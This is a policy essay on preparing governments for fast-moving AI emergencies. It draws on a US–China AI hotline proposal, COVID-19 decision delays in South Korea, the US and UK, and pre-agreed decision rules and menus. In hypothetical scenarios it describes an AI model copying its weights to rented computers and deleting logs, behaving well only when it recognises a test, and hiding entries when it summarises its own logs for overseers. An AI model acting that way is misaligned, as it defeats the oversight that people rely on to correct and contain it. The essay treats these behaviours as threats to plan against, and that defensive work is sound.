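A government that has launched a cyberattack with AI agents could call the victim and claim that the agents had escaped. This excuse would be easy to make and hard to disprove. In 2023, China said that its balloon over the United States was a civilian airship that had blown off course, and the United States didn't believe it.

In an invented example, American officials think an intrusion from China is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. Beijing would call it an accident 80% of the time if it were one, and 40% of the time if it were an attack. Beijing's denial of an attack would therefore raise the chance of an accident from 50% to only 67%.

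Now suppose Beijing also sends the agents' addresses and the passwords they have stolen, which lets American engineers stop the agents. An honest government might still do this 80% of the time, but an attacker might do it only 5% of the time, because it would be sabotaging its own operation. The chance that this was an accident then rises to 94%. So the most convincing message helps the recipient whether or not the explanation is true. The chance shouldn't reach 100%, because an attacker could still sacrifice a small operation to hide a larger one.

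Honest messages carry a different risk because they can reveal weaknesses. A warning may show a rival that an American company can't control its agents, or that it has an unreleased model able to break into a well-defended network. A Chinese official who describes the intrusion also shows the Americans what Chinese monitoring can detect and perhaps which power company failed to secure its network. Triolo told VOA that how long the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

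Officials can reduce the problem by deciding beforehand what a first message must contain. It could identify the affected addresses, the time the activity began and a way to block it, without describing the model or the flaw it used. Specialists could ask for more if blocking failed. A short message is better even though it leaves out some useful evidence, because a nervous official is more likely to send it and legal review is less likely to delay it for days.

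### A habit of talking, or a symbol

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. On this view, even a basic channel is useful because officials learn each other's names and what the other side considers dangerous. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the dialogue could help build confidence, though he thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

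Sceptics say leaders have announced a hotline because doing so is easy and commits them to nothing. Much of the American–Chinese record supports them. The two militaries signed an agreement on regular maritime safety talks in January 1998, but three years later the ambassador still couldn't get an answer about Hainan. By 2023 they had held years of meetings and set up a dedicated telephone link, and China still refused the call.

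Since 1988, the United States and Russia (before it, the Soviet Union) have exchanged routine notifications, including notices of missile launches, through centres staffed around the clock. When Russia suspended its main nuclear arms treaty with the United States in February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it said it would keep sending the launch notices. Routine messages between duty officers seem to survive political anger better than calls between ministers, perhaps because nobody has to decide each time whether sending one is a concession.

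That favours starting the AI channel with small, frequent messages. If the two desks exchanged notices of minor intrusions every week, silence would be a warning, and a serious report would arrive in a familiar form. If they save the line for catastrophes, they may not find out who answers until the first one happens. If the channel still had no desk and no test schedule after a year, the sceptics would be right about it.

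Preventing emergencies would also take agreements other than a hotline. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, proposes that the US-China AI dialogue next address what developers must do before they release a system. Such rules would make some emergency calls unnecessary, but they wouldn't cover systems that a company uses only in-house.

Those systems are also the hardest to discuss on a hotline. Suppose an American company has a model that speeds up its research tenfold and may soon slip out of control. Nothing has crossed a border, so no plausible trigger requires a call. If Washington calls anyway, it tells its main rival that a decisive lead may be weeks away, and Chinese leaders might respond by speeding up their own AI work, stealing the weights or sabotaging the data centre. If it doesn't call, American officials have to decide whether to halt the model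 without knowing whether China would use the pause to catch up. They could use the hotline to ask, but they would have no good way to check the answer without inspections, and The Straits Times quotes Chan as saying that an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

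## Did prepared capacities speed up decisions in the COVID-19 pandemic?

COVID-19 is a useful test of whether preparation makes governments act faster, because infections grew exponentially, officials had to decide on uncertain evidence, and countries had prepared in different ways. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that British infections were doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March 2020. At that rate, a government that waited a week faced more than three times as many infections. The hypothetical AI takeoff in the earlier example was much slower, with a doubling every 15 days.

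The dates of government decisions are better evidence about preparation than death rates, which also depend on the age of a country's population, its wealth and how early the virus arrived. From the dates, we can count how many days a government took to approve a test, pass a law or order people to stay at home.

### South Korea's test

In 2015 South Korea had an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a deadlier coronavirus that spread mainly in hospitals. According to *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, the country learned that a single late diagnosis could turn a patient into a super-spreader. It then created an emergency authorisation for tests, which lets laboratories use a new test before it has normal approval.

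Doctors confirmed South Korea's first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020. A week later, when the country had four known cases, health officials met test manufacturers at Seoul's main railway station, Reuters reported in March 2020. *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development* describes how officials had screened the country's biotech firms and invited about 20 of them. The officials shared what they knew about the virus and promised fast approval. The first prototype was ready one week after the first meeting.

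South Korea's health authorities could use the first authorised test kits from 4 February, according to *Public Health Emergency and Crisis Management*, though *COVID-19 in South Korea* dates the first approval to 7 February. These dates are 15 and 18 days after the country's first case. Before the end of February, South Korea could carry out more than 15,000 tests a day. By 28 March it had tested 369,530 people, more than any other country at the time, according to *Evaluation of Four Commercial Kits for SARS-CoV-2 Real-Time Reverse-Transcription Polymerase Chain Reaction*.

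South Korean regulators saved time by accepting weaker evidence. They authorised test kits without clinical validation, knowing that the first ones might be poor, and had more than 100 laboratories cross-check early samples. So South Korea had largely decided in advance, as part of its emergency procedure, how much evidence a test would need.

South Korea was not clearly faster, measured in days, than it had been in the 2015 MERS outbreak. *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* reports that the national health agency at first did all the MERS testing itself. Regional laboratories joined on 30 May, commercial ones on 3 June and 40 hospitals on 6 June. The paper dates the first case to 11 May, but doctors didn't confirm it until 20 May. Commercial laboratories therefore joined 14 days after confirmation, and the first COVID-19 kit took about as long.

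But the job in 2020 was harder, because companies had to develop a test for a new virus. Officials also started much earlier in the epidemic. In 2015 they expanded testing after the virus had spread through hospitals, whereas in 2020 they had kits about two weeks before the first large outbreak, in the city of Daegu. Preparation seems to have made officials start sooner rather than work faster.

A rehearsal may have helped too. Reuters reported that about two dozen South Korean specialists had held an exercise in December 2019 about a family who caught an unknown pneumonia in China. They worked out how to identify the cause and used the method in January. This is better evidence for rehearsals than RAND's exercises are, though the specialists were lucky to pick almost exactly the right scenario.

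### The same power in the United States

The United States also confirmed its first case on 20 January and had a similar legal power. Congress had created an emergency authorisation for medical products years earlier, mainly to prepare for biological attacks. *Development of Medical Countermeasures to Middle East Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus* reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used it for a MERS test after the health secretary declared a potential emergency in May 2013. That was two years before the outbreak that led South Korea to create its own version.

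| | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First confirmed case | 20 January | 20 January |
| First COVID-19 test authorised | 4 or 7 February | 4 February |
| Who made it | A private company | The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) |
| What followed | More companies released kits | Many state laboratories couldn't get the test to work |

The FDA authorised the CDC's test at least as quickly as South Korea authorised its first kit. But after the CDC sent its test to state laboratories, many of them soon found that one component gave unreliable results. Hospital and university laboratories could have filled the gap with their own tests. Outside emergencies, the FDA usually let them use these without approval, but once the health secretary had declared an emergency, the FDA expected them to get an emergency authorisation first. The FDA relaxed this policy on 29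 February, 25 days after authorising the CDC's test.

So a power meant to speed things up also created a new queue. The main difference was that South Korean officials asked about 20 companies for a test, while the American government at first relied on one of its own agencies. A government that sent every dangerous AI model to a single testing centre would run a similar risk, even if the centre's staff were excellent.

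*COVID-19 in South Korea* notes that many experts later thought the country's preparations since MERS were insufficient, partly because it hadn't built specialised hospitals for infectious diseases. Some also thought the government should have banned entry from China early on.

The decision about the border was different from the one about tests. If the virus had died out in January, calling 20 companies to a meeting would have cost almost nothing, but a travel ban would have been expensive and would have angered a large neighbour. Better laboratories could help officials find out how many infected travellers were arriving, but officials would still have to judge how much economic and diplomatic damage was worth accepting to keep them out.

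### A law in four days and a late lockdown

British officials had been working on a draft bill for an influenza pandemic since an exercise in 2016, and they adapted it for COVID-19. The Coronavirus Act went through Parliament in four sitting days and became law on 25 March 2020, according to the Institute for Government's *Coronavirus Act 2020*, but nobody has measured how much time the draft saved.

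The Act became law two days after Boris Johnson, the prime minister, announced the lockdown. Ministers made England's stay-at-home rules on 26 March under a public health law from 1984 that was already in force, rather than under the new Act. Having a draft bill ready made the Act quicker to pass, but it didn't speed up England's lockdown. The Act mattered more in Scotland and Northern Ireland, whose governments used it for their own rules. It also made it easier for public services to cope with staff shortages.

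The delay was in recognising the danger and deciding what to do. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises ministers, first met about COVID-19 on 22 January, 61 days before the lockdown. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, all four governments in the United Kingdom knew that up to 80% of people could become infected in a reasonable worst case, yet February was "a lost month". The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* notes that the Cabinet didn't meet during that month's school holiday and that Johnson didn't chair any meetings of the government's emergency committee.

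Officials also didn't know how far the virus had spread. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* attributes this to limited testing and poor surveillance, made worse by misleading assurances from the health department that Britain was well prepared. It wasn't clear until 13 March that there were several times as many cases as previously estimated.

The system for scientific advice sometimes added to the delay. On 11 February, Ferguson's group published an estimate of how many infected people would die. The government's modelling committee wanted comparable figures from several independent groups, so it didn't include such an estimate in its consensus statement until after 1 March, at least 19 days later. This criticism comes from Ferguson, whose own group's work was involved. Checking one team's numbers against another's is normally sensible, but infections that double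 every four days grow about 27-fold in 19 days, so waiting for the check could do more harm than using a moderately wrong estimate.

Some scientists recommended drastic action sooner. Channel 4 News' *UK government was advised to have lockdown two weeks earlier* (2020) revealed a 9 March paper by Steven Riley, also at Imperial College, that urged the government to abandon its policy of only slowing the virus.

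Ministers instead tightened the rules in steps. On 16 March they told people to work from home. They announced school closures on 18 March, closed pubs and restaurants on 20 March and ordered the lockdown on 23 March. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *100,000 infections every day* gives these dates and estimates that about 100,000 people a day were catching the virus by the time of the lockdown.

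### How many lives a week was worth

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) concludes that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier. According to the modelling it cites, about 23,000 fewer people would then have died in England by 1 July 2020, or 48% of the deaths in the first wave. The Inquiry also thinks earlier advisory measures might have made a compulsory lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

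The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* said that the report's executive summary was too certain in claiming that modelling had "established" the reduction, because the result depended on assumptions. The summary also described a scenario in which only the lockdown came a week earlier, but Ferguson confirmed that the model had also moved the voluntary measures of 16 March. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah replied for the Inquiry that "established" was "too definitive" but that the finding about timing rested on all the evidence, not on one model.

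Moving only the lockdown earlier would probably have saved fewer than 23,000 lives, because the voluntary measures were already slowing the virus. But the model's scenario, in which ministers took every step a week sooner, is more useful for judging a slow government.

Other critics reject the estimate altogether. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson call it speculative modelling presented as fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis that found lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average, and another study in which countries that acted earlier did not have fewer excess deaths.

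Those studies are a good reason not to credit government orders with everything people did to protect themselves. But an average across many countries doesn't measure the effect of acting a week earlier in a country where infections were more than tripling every week. If all the measures together stopped that growth, taking them a week earlier should have prevented roughly 70% of infections, so an estimate of 48% fewer deaths is not unreasonably high. If people would have stayed at home even without orders, the true figure is lower. The estimate of 23,000 deaths is best treated as an illustration of how much harm delay can do, and its margin of error is wide and partly unknown.

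### Capacity, the wrong plan or the will to choose

In the spring of 2020 Britain lacked testing capacity and had planned for a different disease. The Institute for Government's *Coronavirus (Covid-19)* traces British planning to a 2011 influenza strategy. The first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), on preparedness, found that the planning was flawed and had failed citizens. South Korea also planned around its last outbreak, but that was of a coronavirus, which officials had learned to stop by finding and isolating every case. British planners mostly expected a flu that nobody could stop, so they prepared to cope with its effects.

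The Inquiry recommends planning for several scenarios, arguing that the more scenarios decision-makers have considered in advance, the faster they can react (summary reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry*, 2025). This is plausible, but the Inquiry based this judgement on one badly handled emergency and did not measure the effect.

The government took longer to act in autumn than in March, although it had far fewer excuses for delay. By then it had mass testing, a regular survey of infections, legal powers it had already used, and experience of what happened when it waited.

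| Decision | When the need was clear, or advisers recommended action | When the government acted | Delay |
|---|---|---|---:|
| First lockdown | By 13 March: true scale of infections clear | 23 March | 10 days |
| Two-week "firebreak" in Wales | 5 October: advice that more restrictions were needed | 23 October | 18 days |
| Second lockdown in England | Mid-September: first advice to restrict | 31 October (announced) | 6 weeks |

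In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the Inquiry's chair, Hallett (2025), blames much of the autumn delay on Johnson's "oscillation", his habit of changing his mind and reversing settled decisions. Mark Sedwill, the head of the civil service, had tried to use formal meetings to force a decision and make the government keep to it, but he admitted that this didn't change how Johnson made decisions with his closest advisers. Hallett also describes a chaotic culture in Downing Street, in which the loudest people prevailed and others, particularly women, often went unheard.

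Voting rules, as well as chaos, delayed decisions. In November, Northern Ireland's ministers spent four days in a meeting about extending restrictions by two weeks. Ministers from one party twice used a special vote to block proposals from the health department. The procedure has a good purpose, which is to stop one community from imposing decisions on the other, but it let a minority of ministers delay an urgent choice.

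Scotland had much of the same scientific advice as England and introduced strict local measures quickly. Cases grew more gradually there, and it avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. The comparison is imperfect because infection rates and populations differed, but it suggests that England could have decided sooner with the knowledge and powers it had.

"Lack of will" is still slightly unfair, because ministers were weighing deaths from the virus against lost jobs, missed schooling and loneliness. They didn't know when a vaccine would arrive, and some people who understood the evidence well thought a second lockdown would do more harm than good. Specialists could estimate how fast infections would grow, but ministers had to decide how much harm to accept to slow them.

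Sedwill's difficulty suggests that better procedures have a limited effect if the person at the top won't settle on a decision. Hallett agrees with several witnesses that crisis training would probably help ministers decide in time. Experience seems to have helped eventually. After two bad winters or springs of lockdown decisions, all four governments delayed their plans to relax restrictions when the Delta variant spread in 2021, which gave them time to vaccinate more people.

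### When the best-prepared countries had more deaths

A comparison across countries might show whether Britain and the United States were exceptions. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scores countries out of 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. It also covers their health systems, compliance with international norms and the wider risks they face. The United States ranked first, the United Kingdom second and South Korea ninth.

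*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found no correlation between a country's score and either its deaths or the time it took to detect and respond to the virus. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) later followed the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom over time. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and a useful index should correlate negatively with deaths.

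| Period | Correlation between index score and COVID-19 deaths per person |
|---|---:|
| Early in the pandemic | 0.52 |
| By the end of 2020 | None |
| By July 2021 | −0.55 |

The better-prepared European countries had more deaths at first but fewer by July 2021. One likely reason for the early deaths is that high-scoring countries tend to be rich and well connected, so travellers brought the virus there early. By 2021, the same countries were vaccinating quickly. Their preparation, or simply their wealth, may therefore have helped more over the long emergency than in the first weeks.

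Incomplete death counts are another problem, especially in comparisons that include poorer countries. Suppose a well-prepared country has 1,000 deaths per million people and records 90% of them, while a poorly prepared one has 2,000 and records 30%. The official figures will be 900 and 600, so the poorly prepared country appears to have done better.

This happened on a large scale. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* reports that better-prepared countries counted infections and deaths more completely, and cites an estimate that the true number of deaths worldwide was at least three times the official one. Researchers can correct for undercounted deaths by using *excess deaths*, the number of deaths above what they would expect in normal years. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* did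 this for the first wave, and in its analysis of the deaths that official figures had missed, the index's score for detection stood out from the other scores.

In a 2023 paper in *BMJ Global Health*, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues corrected for undercounting and age and found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths. Some of these researchers had worked on the index, so independent confirmation would be valuable. Prepared countries also tend to be wealthy and have good hospitals, so the effects are hard to separate. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) still describe the differences between countries as incompletely explained in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*.

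These corrected studies are moderately good evidence that preparation saves lives over a whole pandemic, but poor evidence that it makes leaders decide sooner. The index can show that a country has laboratories and an emergency plan, but someone still has to use them. Britain, for example, scored high but lost time in February 2020.

### How an AI emergency would differ

Of the six stages of a response, preparation in these cases helped most with detection and with carrying out measures that governments saw as requiring little sacrifice to start. A draft bill also shortened the search for legal authority, though that search wasn't what delayed England's lockdown. Choosing a measure that required large sacrifices remained slow even when the evidence, the powers and the staff were in place. Britain took ten days to choose in March, twice as long as the prepared government in the earlier example.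 In autumn it took six weeks, longer than the whole unprepared response in that example.

Such delays would probably do more harm in a fast takeoff. COVID-19 infections grew quickly, but the damage built up over time, and the Inquiry finds that even a late lockdown saved many lives. If an AI system escapes permanently after three weeks, a measure that arrives in the fourth week may achieve nothing. Ministers could try to do better in later waves of the pandemic, but they might not get another chance in a takeoff.

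A virus doesn't plan either. The Alpha variant spread faster in late 2020 because of mutation and selection, which the Inquiry considers entirely foreseeable. South Korea could find faulty test kits by comparing results from 100 laboratories, because the virus didn't change its behaviour when someone tested for it. If an AI model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, 100 laboratories could all reach the same wrong answer.

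The most important difference between South Korea's experience and an AI emergency may be who owns the information. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, after which any competent laboratory could start designing a test. In an AI emergency, the equivalent information would be in one company's logs and unreleased models. South Korean officials shared what they knew with companies and offered them a market for their test kits, so both sides gained by moving fast. An official who asks a developer for evidence that could lead to its best model being shut down has much less to offer, and may need a legal power to get it.

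## Which choices have to be worked out before the window opens?

British ministers took six weeks to order a second lockdown, although they already had mass testing, scientific advice and legal powers they had used before. More capacity would have saved little of that time, because they spent most of it deciding. Officials can do part of this work before an emergency without committing to a decision.

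An invented example shows which choices have to be worked out in advance. At 2 p.m. on a Tuesday, a frontier developer calls the government. Overnight, one of its AI agents sent an encrypted file to rented computers at two cloud companies, one in Virginia and one in Singapore. The file is about the size of the model's weights, and 40 minutes of logs are missing. The company thinks the most likely cause is a badly configured backup, but it can't rule out that the model has copied itself. Several hundred hospitals and banks use the same model.

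### Why the choice takes so long

Specialists can estimate how likely it is that a working copy has escaped, but how many delayed operations are worth accepting to reduce a small chance of catastrophe depends on values as well as evidence.

Longer discussion doesn't always bring experts closer to a favourite option. For RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 24 American experts judged 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds in early 2025. They were not optimistic about most of the measures and grew more sceptical over time. The panel was small and considered policy in general, not emergency orders. Still, a government that deliberates early may end up with several options that everyone dislikes, and it will need a way to pick one.

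It may also be unclear who should make these choices. The developer controls the original model, but the cloud companies, one of which is abroad, control the rented computers. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* asks who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency, and who speaks to the public when false messages are spreading. Even within the American government, three bills before Congress would each give the main role to a different agency.

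Whoever decides may fear being blamed for a false alarm. In 1976, American health officials vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came. Some recipients developed a rare paralysing illness, the programme stopped, and the next administration dismissed the head of the Centers for Disease Control. If an official suspends the model on Tuesday, angry hospitals will complain that evening, whereas an official who waits can say that the evidence was unclear, at least until a copy starts doing damage.

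The losses are also unequal, because a shutdown badly hurts the developer and its customers, while almost everyone shares the danger of an escape. The developer therefore has the strongest reason to argue against a shutdown, and it also holds most of the evidence. Agreement should be easier to reach before any incident, when no company knows whether it will be the one that has to shut down.

### Naming who decides and what counts

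A government can decide in advance who may authorize each kind of action without deciding which action to take. It might let a duty officer disconnect particular computers for 12 hours, require a minister's approval to suspend a model for all its customers, and leave anything larger to the head of government. It also needs to name a deputy for each of them.

On 11 September 2001, Ben Sliney was on his first day in charge of operations at the American air traffic command centre. Within minutes of learning that a plane had hit the Pentagon, he ordered every civilian aircraft to land. Nobody had given such an order before, but about 4,500 aircraft landed safely. This suggests that someone with clear responsibility can choose quickly even without a plan for the event, though it is only one case, and landing planes is much easier to reverse than most emergency measures.

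The Singapore computers need a separate arrangement, and any disruption to banks in several countries would need one too. Chatham House suggests extending the crisis arrangements of the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities, to cover shocks caused by AI.

Officials can also agree on which facts will matter. In the example, they would want to know whether the file is complete, whether anyone or anything has run it, and whether the rented computers have contacted others. They should decide in advance what happens if the answers are still unclear after 12 hours, since a rule that required certainty would benefit a model that deleted its logs.

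A plan should refer to specific facts, such as transferred weights and missing logs, because this leaves less room for legal dispute than making everything depend on whether the event is a "loss of control". Stix and colleagues found that definitions of the term differ. Several influential ones imply that there is no clear way to regain control, but the EU's code of practice doesn't necessarily require this. A copy on two known computers, which people could still switch off, might therefore meet the EU's definition but not the others.

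### Ranking harms before they happen

Stix and colleagues charted 12 scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), using economic damage as a stand-in for both. Economic damage makes very different events comparable, but it is a poor measure of deaths or lost freedoms.

In the example, a day without the model would be fairly severe for the hospitals but end when the service returned. An escaped copy might do no harm this week but be impossible to remove by next month. Officials who look only at severity would keep the service on for the hospitals, while those who care most about persistence would accept the outage.

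Ministers could find out in an afternoon where their values differ by comparing hypothetical pairs of harms, such as a one-day outage at 300 hospitals and a 1% chance that an AI escapes permanently. They may not settle their disagreements, but the person in charge would know that two ministers disagree about values, and wouldn't spend the emergency asking specialists for more data. New ministers would have to repeat the exercise after an election.

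A government can also make the ranking easier by reducing one of the harms. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know that food, medicine and power supplies can withstand it. Suspending the model is a much easier choice if every hospital has practised working for a day without it. Such backup systems are a standing capacity that can shorten deliberation.

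### A short menu and a first step

For the suspected copy, a menu might have four items.

| Measure | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly watch the rented computers | May reveal where else the model has gone | Gives any copy more time to spread |
| Disconnect those computers and save their contents | Stops the known copies and keeps the evidence | Warns any other copies; needs Singapore's help |
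| Suspend the model for all customers | Stops the original from helping its copies | Disrupts hospitals and banks; doesn't stop copies elsewhere |
| Close every data centre where a copy might be running | May stop copies that nobody has found | Does great damage; may still miss some copies |

Each item also needs a condition for ending it, such as completing a search for dormant copies of the system. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system may leave such copies on other devices.

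Even the options that officials will probably reject are worth studying. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines the feasibility and risks of shutting down the global internet, releasing specialised AI to fight the rogue system, and setting off a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere to wreck electronics below. A government could in principle do any of these alone and at short notice. A frightened leader will probably ask about them, and officials who already know the drawbacks can answer in minutes.

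The most useful thing to agree on is a reversible first step. Suppose disconnecting the rented computers for 12 hours does 1 unit of harm, and a permanent escape would do 1,000. If the report that the model has copied itself is true, suppose the model has a 60% chance of escaping permanently if officials do nothing, and a 40% chance if they disconnect the computers. Disconnecting them would then prevent an expected 200 units of harm, so it is worthwhile if there is more than a 0.5% chance that the report is true.

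Closing the data centres as well might cause a loss of 90 units and cut the chance of a permanent escape from 40% to 10%. If the report is true, that cut reduces the expected loss by 300 units, so officials would need to be at least 30% confident in the report to justify the closure.

An official who thinks an escape would do only 100 units of harm would never close the data centres, but would still disconnect the rented computers if the report had more than a 5% chance of being true. Two people who disagree tenfold about the danger can therefore agree to disconnect the rented computers at two o'clock and use the next 12 hours to argue about the rest.

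The officials who ran the swine flu programme missed a chance to do this. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the government in 1978, criticised them for treating vaccine production and vaccination as a single decision. The officials could have produced the vaccine, stored it and waited to see whether the disease spread.

No first step is perfectly reversible. Engineers can reconnect a computer, but disconnecting it will already have warned any copy of the AI running elsewhere. If the specialists think other copies are likely, secretly monitoring the computer for an hour may be a better first step.

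### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment settles more in advance than a menu does, because it also specifies which measure to take. Winter and Bullock count such commitments among the flexible tools, but the commitments leave open only whether and when the measure applies.

In the example, a law might require the developer to suspend a model for all customers within an hour if the model's weights may have reached a computer outside the developer's control. This would spare officials Tuesday's argument about hospitals and banks. It would also protect them from blame, because they would be following a rule that legislators had already debated.

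But if the file turns out to be a backup, the rule will have shut down hospital systems unnecessarily. If the model has copied itself, suspending the original doesn't stop the copies in Virginia and Singapore. The developer could also argue about what "may have reached" means, or avoid looking closely at where its files go.

A commitment doesn't always end the deliberation either. In 2012 President Obama described the use of chemical weapons in Syria as a red line. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed many hundreds of people in August 2013, he prepared air strikes, asked Congress to approve them, and then accepted a deal with Russia to remove Syria's declared weapons. Supporters say the deal eliminated more weapons than bombing would have, while critics say it made later American threats less believable. Both could be right, in which case being able to reconsider was valuable even though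 doing so hurt American credibility.

A safer version would commit officials to the first step and a deadline. If weights may have left the developer's systems, the duty officer disconnects the receiving computers for 12 hours, and a named minister has to choose from the menu within that time. If the minister doesn't choose in time, the computers stay disconnected for another 12 hours. This settles a less disruptive measure in advance and leaves the more disruptive ones for the minister to decide. Winter and Bullock also mention rules that require companies to reduce a risk but let them choose how. Such rules would work here only if the government trusted the developer's account.

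Committing to a large measure makes more sense when the window is too short for any discussion, or when nearly every plausible version of the emergency calls for the same response.

### Agreements that can't wait

Delay is usually valuable because people learn things that help them choose. But it harms some agreements by giving people time to learn who would gain by refusing to sign.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could promise to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits, whichever reaches superintelligence first. Either country might prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Once one country has won, it no longer has a reason to share. The same problem arises within a country. Almost all Americans might agree today that no small group should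 be able to seize the government, but people who later see a chance to do so will resist any restriction.

Moorhouse gives a numerical example in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). Suppose the winner of the race would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, and each side has an even chance of winning. Suppose also that every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to a government. Racing is then worth as much to each side as a guaranteed 100 units, whereas an even split would give each side 5,000.

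The deal becomes less attractive to whichever side pulls ahead. At an 80% chance of winning, the gamble is worth about 1,600 guaranteed units, so the leader should still accept the split. Above about 92%, the gamble is worth more than the 5,000 units the split guarantees, so the leader should refuse.

The case for signing depends heavily on the assumption about how governments value resources. A government that wanted only the largest amount on average would value the even gamble at 5,000.5 units and have no reason to sign. The two sides also need similar beliefs about the odds. If each thought it had a 95% chance of winning, no division of the 10,000 units would satisfy both.

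Enforcement is harder still, because the winner might be strong enough to ignore any punishment. Forethought discusses letting both countries grow at the same pace so that neither can win by a single violation, or building AI systems that enforce the terms even against their makers. Moorhouse is unsure whether this would work but is more hopeful than not. That seems optimistic, because governments would have to sign the agreement before anyone had tested the enforcement systems.

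Signing too soon is also a risk. Moorhouse cites Russia in the 1990s, where the government handed out vouchers for shares of national wealth and most people quickly sold them for very little. A time limit would reduce the harm from a bad deal. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for instance, allowed for a review after 30 years. But if one country is much stronger when the deal expires, it can dictate the next one, and both sides may race to be the stronger country.

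Several people replied to Moorhouse in the comments on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026). Michael Dickens wrote that if the two governments are willing to cooperate at all, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement on how to do it safely. OscarD feared wars and threats between two lasting powers and preferred a single, jointly built superintelligence.

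Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted that some useful deals may be possible only early, but doubted that anyone yet knows what a wise deal would look like. He suggested agreeing on general principles and trusting better-informed people to interpret them later. This avoids fixing the details too soon, but it could let the stronger side impose its own interpretation. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the American–Chinese deal proposed in *AI 2040*, argues that an agreement should narrow what the parties can bargain over, because otherwise the outcome still depends on brute force.

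The case for working out choices in advance is strongest for agreements that leave later choices open. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a temporary ban on sending settlement probes beyond the solar system, to give people more time to decide how to govern space. To prepare for a fast takeoff, the United States and China could each promise to hold back for 30 days if the other halts a dangerous model. An American official deciding whether to halt would then worry less about losing the lead, provided that inspectors could check whether China was keeping its promise.

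### Asking AI for advice about AI

AI tools could shorten deliberation by searching the developer's logs, collecting evidence on each option and drafting a brief for the minister. There is little evidence so far that they help officials choose better in an emergency. RAND researchers, including Jessica Jensen and Glen Woodbury, have mapped the AI tools that might help emergency managers, but their work doesn't test whether anyone decides faster with them.

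There is better evidence on finding common ground. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had an AI system write statements summarising what small groups of British people thought about political questions. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided. The participants weren't officials, though, and no lives depended on their choices. A similar tool might help ministers with the ranking exercise, which leaves time to notice the tool's mistakes.

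Officials also have to be able and willing to use the tools. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that procurement rules and privacy concerns could keep advanced AI out of government at important moments. Leaders might also follow only the advice they like, as some do with human advisers. An AI system that flatters its user would make this worse. Officials who try the tools in rehearsals can find these problems early.

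In the example, the obvious tool might be the model that may have escaped. If it hid its activity from the developer, it could also leave the important entries out of its summary for the government. Suppose it summarises 10,000 log entries and misreports 10 of them. A specialist who checks 100 entries at random has about a 10% chance of finding any of the 10. The same check would almost certainly reveal a careless tool that got 5% of the entries wrong, so it protects much better against mistakes than against deception.

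A government could keep an older model from a different developer on its own computers, with permission to read files but not to change them or contact other systems. The older model would probably be less capable, and models from different companies may share some faults because they are trained on similar material. Specialists should therefore start with the records around the missing 40 minutes instead of a random sample, and compare the developer's logs with those of the cloud companies. AI is safest for work that people can check quickly, such as finding every computer that received the file, and least safe for judging whether the suspect model is dangerous.

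The table shows how much a government needs to settle in advance for windows of different lengths. For each length, the government also needs to have settled everything in the rows above.

| Length of window | What standing capacity alone can do | What the government must already have settled |
|---|---|---|
| Several months | Investigate, consult the people affected and let legislators debate a response | Agreements that depend on nobody knowing who will win |
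| Three weeks | Confirm the danger, draft options and carry out the one officials choose | Who decides, and who replaces them if they are absent |
| Three days | Assess the report and brief the person in charge | The criteria, a rough ranking of harms and a short menu |
| Twelve hours | Pass on the warning and carry out an order | A reversible first step that a duty officer can order alone |
| One hour | Alert people, but probably not bring them together | An if-then commitment that needs no further approval |
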